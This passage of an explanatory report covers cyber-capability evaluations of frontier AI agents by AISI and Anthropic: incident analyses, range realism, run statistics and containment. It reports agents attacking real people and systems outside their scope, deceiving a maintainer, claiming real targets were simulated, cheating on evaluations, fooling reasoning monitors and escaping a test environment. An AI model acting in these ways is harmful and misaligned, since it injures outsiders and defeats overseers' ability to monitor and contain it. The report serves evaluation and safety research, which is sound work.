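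Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that the company was real but mistakenly assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus went ahead much less often. Both models attacked real systems in the original runs, but a clearer statement of what was authorized would probably have done more to stop Opus than the other model.

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the AISI incident on 23 October. AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), used simulated copies of the original exercise. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. When they edited the summary to say that the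 target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation, the attack rate did not fall.

Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also wrongly described real targets as simulated but never described simulated targets as real, whereas an agent that was merely confused should sometimes make the second mistake too.

These results are hard to reconcile fully with Anthropic's finding that unambiguous proof made Mythos 5 stop, because a statement that the target is a real person sounds unambiguous. However, the two teams studied different incidents, and a sentence in a summary may have influenced the model less than evidence it encountered while working.

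Anthropic compared models by replaying the AISI incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the log, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This is compatible with the single such attack in 43 original runs, because few runs may ever reach that point. The comparison between models is more useful than the 83% figure because all four started from the same place. However, the other three had to continue from Mythos 5's decisions, which they might never have made themselves.

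In Anthropic's simulated version of the Irregular incident, newer models also took severely harmful actions less often, in roughly 30% of runs for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize that they are being evaluated.

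Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the agent wrote that its targets were fake. Their results for Mythos 5 support this, since its stated belief had so little influence on its actions. They found similar but less prominent problems in other developers' models, so a stated belief may deserve more weight for those models. AISI also cautions that written reasoning alone can't establish what drove a model's actions, according to The Indian Express.

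Invalid reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package because they accepted the model's persuasive argument that it was in a simulation.

So far, the detailed analyses come from organizations with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic trained Claude, and AISI designed the exercise that went wrong. Both planned to have METR review their incidents independently. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement covering the four incidents in Irregular's environments, which gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. In August, AISI was still working out the scope of its review. METR does not appear to have published findings from either review.

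### What case reports can establish

AISI had assumed that a model with alignment training wouldn't need to be told to leave outsiders alone. One well-documented run was enough to show that this assumption was unsafe. Nobody instructed the agent to deceive the maintainer, so the run also shows that an agent can turn to deception on its own during an assigned task.

Evaluators can turn the recorded circumstances of these incidents into tests. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no solution in scope, a situation it had never tested before the incidents.

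Public reports don't give a full count of either the attacks or the opportunities for them, so they can't show how common the behaviour is. AISI's alert went off because one agent used Tor, and staff found the actions in other runs only by going through all the logs. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. A developer that never searches its records will have no incidents to disclose, so the number of known incidents depends on how hard people look as well as on how agents behave.

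The question of belief is open for a different reason. Each replay used in resampling starts from a log in which the agent has already begun to go wrong, and runs in a simulation that the agent may recognize as one. Resampling can still show which facts change an agent's actions, which is often what an evaluator needs to know to write better instructions.

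## Limits of range-based evaluation

A range can make an agent look more or less capable than it would be against a real company, and sometimes nobody can tell which. If an agent succeeds even though the range made its task harder than a real attack, the success is strong evidence of capability. If a mistake in the range helped the agent succeed, evaluators have to work out how much the mistake contributed.

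### How Zero Energy differs from a real network

Both Astra models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, in every completed run. AISI published a long list of ways the range differs from a real network, and Help Net Security summarizes most of them. In the table below, "too high" means a condition probably makes the models look more capable than they would be against a live company with similar security controls. These ratings are inferences from what each condition adds or removes.

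| Condition | Effect on apparent capability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Too high for the public product | Refusals and classifiers would block some attacks |
| No security team | Too high | Nobody investigated alarms or cut the agent off |
| Router error | Too high | The agent could skip the outer machines |
| Credential Guard off | Too high | Stored login secrets had less protection |
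| Patches from before September 2026 | Too high | Flaws with newer fixes stayed open |
| Narrow goal | Too high for a whole attack | The agent did not have to steal data or stay hidden |
| No cloud identity services | Unclear | They bring different controls and different weaknesses |
| No real users | Unclear | The agent had nobody to deceive, but nobody could notice it either |
| Small network | Unclear | There was less to search, but also less to exploit |
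| No old, neglected systems | Too low | These often give an intruder an easier route |
| Internet off | Too low | The agent could not look things up or download tools |
| Limited budget and scaffolding | Too low | More tokens or better software around the model could help |
| No human steering the agent | Too low for an assisted attacker | A skilled person could redirect an agent that got stuck |

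Counting the rows does not give the overall direction, because one condition can outweigh several others. The router error may be the most important. AISI intended the agents to break into the range's outer machines first and work inwards, but the router accepted connections that falsely appeared to come from inside the range. The agents could therefore reach protected services and domain controllers (the servers that manage accounts on a Windows network) directly from their own machine. Diario TI reports that AISI's review of the range had missed the fault.

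According to Mathur, AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", although the agents had no login credentials. The result therefore covers what the models can do once they can reach the internal network. If an agent reaches that network from outside with probability *g*, its chance of completing the whole attack is *g* multiplied by its chance of success from there. GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of success from that point was close to 1 in this range, but the test did not measure *g*.

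The effect of Credential Guard depends on how the agents won. This Windows feature isolates login secrets, so an intruder who controls a machine can't simply copy them from its memory. If the agents stole secrets that way, the feature might have stopped them, but it would have made little difference to a route that didn't use those secrets.

The range's outdated patches matter most when it is compared with a company that updates promptly. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so the range lacked at least two months of fixes. Many real companies are also behind on updates, and the range may be realistic for them.

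Changing the conditions marked "too low" could not have raised the Astra models' success rate, which was already 100%. It could have made their attacks faster or cheaper, or helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded. In other work, AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast frontier capabilities seem to improve, so a fixed computing budget can distort trends as well as individual scores.

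Evaluators may also lack the time to find a model's best set-up. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their tests less rigorous. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days at most and ended four days before the model's release. Twelve runs of median length would take about 185 hours one after another, nearly twice the 96 hours in four days. AISI must therefore have run some of them at the same time, which left little time to learn from early runs and improve the set-up for later ones.

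### What AISI and the NCSC conclude

AISI regards its results as a minimum. Engadget quotes the institute as saying that the models' novel behaviour suggests capabilities beyond those it measured. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the general argument that when a system completes a task, evaluators learn that it can do at least that much, but not how well the ability carries over to another setting.

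AISI's results are a lower bound on what the models can do in the range as AISI built it, with the network access they were given. A larger budget would not remove the routes that the agents found, but correcting the router might. The models might also achieve less from outside the network or against a company with a security team. AISI names gaining initial access and avoiding or outpacing defenders as remaining barriers for a real attacker.

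Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise hardened organizations. He adds in Infosecurity Magazine that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

This caution is consistent with his view that the newest models could perhaps compromise some UK company networks, because a model could break into weakly protected networks and still fail against most hardened ones. Outsiders can't easily check his view because it also relies on the NCSC's own knowledge of how real companies protect themselves.

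Haigh also expects such attacks to be detectable, according to Diario TI, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours, so it could finish overnight while nobody was on duty. Haigh advises organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. This advice is reasonable despite the range's faults because it doesn't depend on an exact success rate.

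The best way to address the realism problem is to change the conditions one at a time. Besides its planned tests from two starting positions, AISI could run the same model twelve times with the router error corrected and everything else unchanged. If the model still won every time, the error probably mattered little, but if it won only three times, most of the original score depended on the error. Repeating this for Credential Guard and the patches would replace some of the inferences in the table with measurements.

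The ranges AISI has built so far have lacked active defenders. Adding them is harder, because the score then depends on the defender as well as the attacker.

Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that an automated defender cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. Alias Robotics sells such defences, and in its researchers' published experiments, some defenders stopped an attack by making every server unreachable. Evaluators should therefore test against several fixed defenders, from a basic alarm system to an experienced team, and report whether the defended network's services stayed up.

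A cheaper first step would be to give a security team logs of old runs, mixed with ordinary activity, and ask when they would have intervened. This would show whether the attack was noticeable in time, but not how the agent would have responded to being blocked.

### What a small number of runs can show

Even a perfectly realistic range gives an uncertain result if evaluators run it only a few times. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's easier company network, in 3 of 10 runs, so its true success rate could be well above or below 30%.

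A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times, a method for 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is one such method that works fairly well with few runs. For an observed success rate *p* in *n* runs, its two ends are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

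With *p* = 0.3, *n* = 10 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval for Mythos Preview's success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the model succeeds more often than it fails.

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives an interval of zero width when every run has the same result. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs, the interval is 100% to 100%, as if failure were impossible. The chance of 12 straight successes is *p*^12, and setting this to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% lower bound of about 78%.

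The same reasoning applies when evaluators never observe a forbidden action. If the action has probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n* when *n* is large. This result, known as the "rule of three", is the highest rate consistent with observing none at 95% confidence.

| Result | True rate compatible with it |
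|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 runs | About 11% to 60% |
| 30 successes in 100 runs | About 22% to 40% |
| 12 successes in 12 runs | At least about 78% |
| No forbidden actions in 100 runs | Up to about 3% |
| No forbidden actions in 3,000 runs | Up to about 0.1% |

Precision improves slowly with more runs. Ten times as many runs narrow the interval for a 30% success rate to a little more than a third of its width. This imprecision is often acceptable in capability tests, because one verified success proves that an attack is possible under the test conditions.

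Restraint is harder to measure, because even a very low rate of forbidden actions can matter in a widely used product. An agent that leaves its scope once in 1,000 tasks would do so about 1,000 times in a million tasks. To rule out a higher rate, evaluators would need about 3,000 runs with no violations. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost on Zero Energy, those runs would take more than five years of running time and cost about $500,000 in tokens. Evaluators could finish sooner by running many copies of the range at once, but each copy needs its own simulated machines.

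Shorter tasks are better than full ranges for estimating rare behaviour, so evaluators can reserve the full range for attacks that only a long task can reveal. AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise or stable enough. This is safer than stopping as soon as a result looks good, which would favour lucky runs.

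### Why many runs are not many networks

The confidence bounds for Zero Energy describe one model in one network. More runs there would narrow the bounds but would not show how the model would perform in other networks.

Suppose that half of all company networks contain a weakness that an agent can always exploit, and the other half contain none that it can use. Evaluators who test the agent 12 times on one network will see either 12 successes or none, although its average success rate across all networks is 50%. Running the test 1,000 times on the same network would not bring the result any closer to that average.

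Statisticians describe this problem with the correlation between runs on the same network, often written *ρ*. It is 0 if the choice of network makes no difference to the result and 1 if the network decides the result completely. With *m* networks and *k* runs on each, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average is approximately:

*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Evaluators with enough resources for 120 runs could divide them in several ways. The table assumes that *ρ* is 0.5.

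| Networks | Runs on each | Equivalent number of independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | About 2 |
| 12 | 10 | About 22 |
| 40 | 3 | 60 |

Spreading the runs over 40 networks gives about 30 times as much information about the average network as repeating them all on one. The formula also assumes that evaluators picked the networks at random from the kind they want to know about, but AISI designed Zero Energy for a particular purpose. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains that evaluators can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set as the ones they tested, but have no statistical basis for predictions about tasks outside it.

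Evaluators who want more networks would probably need to generate variants from a smaller number of designs, because building 40 networks from scratch would take a lot of work if each took five months. They could change the layout, the accounts and the weaknesses while keeping the goal the same. Simon Vernon of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity education company, told Route Fifty that ranges can often feel "static", and speakers at the same event suggested using AI to make them more responsive.

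Variants from one design still resemble each other, and an agent that learns the designer's habits could do well on all of them. Automatically assembled ranges also tend to lack the coherent story that makes a simulated company believable, as Ghanem found when AISI was choosing how to build its ranges. Evaluators can partly address these problems by reporting results separately for each design.

AISI's HiBayES framework uses statistical models that account for the layered structure of an evaluation, such as repeated runs within tasks. These models can separate chance variation between runs on the same network from differences between networks, but they can't estimate those differences if the evaluators tested only one network.

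### Faulty tasks

Setup errors can move a score in either direction. Zero Energy's router error made the attack easier, while the wrong instructions that some agents received in AISI's July exercise would have lowered a capability score.

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat a run interrupted by a fault. Excluding GPT-6 Astra's interrupted twelfth run on Zero Energy leaves 11 successes in 11 runs and a lower bound of about 76% on its success rate. Counting the run as a failure would give 11 out of 12 and a lower bound of about 66%. Exclusion is fair here because the fault was unrelated to the agent's work, but it would not be if the agent's own attack had crashed the network.

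Evaluators may discover an error months after a test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes recording the configuration of every evaluation, much as companies record changes to live software. If 50 of 1,000 runs turned out to have a faulty setting, evaluators could use these records to find those 50 and exclude or repeat them. Without the records, all 1,000 runs would be in doubt.

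The records can also prevent double counting. According to SC Media, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures about agents reaching real systems to the same issue in one evaluation scenario. Counting each disclosure as a separate failure of range design would overstate how common such failures are.

Better checks before a run would catch some errors. Siddik recommends listing the agent's tools, credentials and routes to other networks, and testing those routes before the agent starts. A connection test from the agent's machine might have revealed Zero Energy's router error and the open internet connection in Irregular's supposedly offline environment.

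Evaluators could also have AI models search a range for mistakes, as AISI did on its own research platform, but engineers would need time to check the models' reports, which would add to the cost of building the range.

Contamination inflates a model's score when the model has already seen a task or its solution, usually in its training data. Before the Astra models solved Zero Energy, the range offered some protection because there was no written solution to memorize. Any later model may have been exposed to information about the range through AISI's technical report or press coverage. Even a general account of what worked could save it time, so evaluators who reuse the range should change the network first.

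An agent can also exploit the test itself during a run. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating doesn't show in the final score, so somebody has to read the logs, which are very long for a range. AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Closing every loophole in advance would be better, but the July finding suggests that evaluators should not assume they have.

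### Ranges that models solve too soon

Zero Energy took five months to build, and the Astra models beat it the first time AISI tested them on it. CursDeGuvernare reports that cyber capabilities in 2026 advanced faster than AISI's forecasts, even though AISI kept raising them during the year.

Designers have little time to replace a range once a model completes it. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which could solve Zero Energy, in September. If AISI had waited until The Last Ones was completed before starting on a replacement, the new range would have been ready just as a model that could solve it was released.

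Once models solve a range every time, a reader might wrongly conclude from the flat success rate that progress has stopped.

Designers can keep a range useful for longer by adding levels of difficulty. They could first close the unintended route, then update the software, then strengthen the barriers between parts of the network, and finally add a security team. Each change would create a new level without requiring a new company network. Testing models at each level would also show which defences stop them, which would help companies decide what to install.

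Another approach is to test agents on real products, as Irregular does in its FrontierCyber suite. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, so the suite can still measure a large improvement. Real products also change with updates, and Irregular does not have to invent their weaknesses.

This approach has its own drawbacks. Irregular withholds the technical details of what Astra found because the flaws may still exist in products that people use, so outsiders can't fully check the results. When a product's maker fixes a flaw, the challenge changes, so a later model may face a harder task under the same name. Evaluators can keep comparisons fair by preserving the old version and testing both models on it, but that version gradually becomes outdated, and details of its flaws may become public.

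### Containment and realism

A more realistic test may also be more dangerous to run. AISI had given its agents internet access because human attackers have it, and in July some agents used it to act against real people. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it was resuming most of its evaluation work after making three changes with NCSC support.

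| Change | What it protects | What it may stop the test from measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls on internet access | People and systems outside the test | How an agent uses public information and tools, and whether it leaves outsiders alone |
| Monitoring while evaluations run | Outsiders, by allowing staff to stop an agent sooner | How a stopped run would have ended, and how the agent behaves when it thinks nobody is watching |
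| Reassessed tasks and environments | Outsiders, by removing conditions that may encourage unsanctioned actions | What an agent does when its instructions are unclear or its task seems impossible |

The internet restrictions make a success, like the Astra models' on Zero Energy, more impressive. They also make GPT-5.6 Sol's failure there harder to interpret, because a real attacker using Sol would have had a connection. Evaluators can partly make up for the missing connection by stocking the range with ordinary tools and documents. These replace much of what an agent would download, but evaluators have to guess in advance what it might need.

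Restrictions also make a clean record less informative. If an agent can't reach any outsider, the absence of attacks on outsiders shows that the containment worked, but not whether the agent would have held back without it. To test restraint, evaluators need to place honeypots inside the contained environment, but the agent may recognize them as artificial.

Some results are incomplete because staff monitor runs and may stop them early. Suppose evaluators run an agent 100 times at Tarn Freight, the invented haulage company. The agent retrieves the payroll record in 60 runs and fails in 30, and staff stop the other 10 because of suspicious activity. If all 100 runs had continued, the agent would have retrieved the record in 60 to 70 of them. If the evaluators discarded the stopped runs, they would report a success rate of 60 out of 90, or 67%, and lose the runs most relevant to safety. They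 should therefore count stopped runs separately and record why each one ended.

Redesigned tasks could hide the behaviour that evaluators want to know about. In AISI's simulated supply-chain test, a more explicit ban on using the internet almost eliminated GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks. Explicit limits are the right choice for a test of hacking skill, since evaluators don't want the model to attack an outsider. But if every test included them, evaluators wouldn't learn how the model acts when a user forgets to set limits.

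The best available approach is to test agents in two settings. Evaluators can measure an agent's skill in an isolated range with clear rules, then test its restraint by giving it vague instructions in an environment where mistakes can't hurt anyone. Neither setting provides direct evidence of how the agent behaves with a real, open connection.

Some in the industry consider that loss too great. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports a debate among security specialists about whether to connect test environments to the internet. Technology firms have isolated such environments for a generation to prevent accidental damage. A live connection would show more about how an agent works in the real world. But the people whose systems the agent could reach have not agreed to take part, and a more accurate score is a poor reason to expose them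 to an attack.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes guidance from 16 October in which US government agencies recommend that agents contact only approved destinations, through a monitored gateway. The agencies also advise operators to define what each agent may do and to confirm that monitoring, network limits and shutdown systems work before restarting agents after an incident. An approved list is a middle option between a closed network and an open one, and would let evaluators provide current documentation, for example, without giving an agent access to everyone online.

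But a gateway is software too, and an agent skilled at finding flaws may be able to break through it. SC Media reports that OpenAI's models did this before the attack on Hugging Face, escaping their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the system that supplied them with software packages. The agencies therefore recommend testing the controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. SandboxEscapeBench, AISI's benchmark for one part of this problem, measures whether agents can break out of containers, a common way of isolating software on a shared machine. It does not cover flaws in network gateways, such as the one OpenAI's models exploited.
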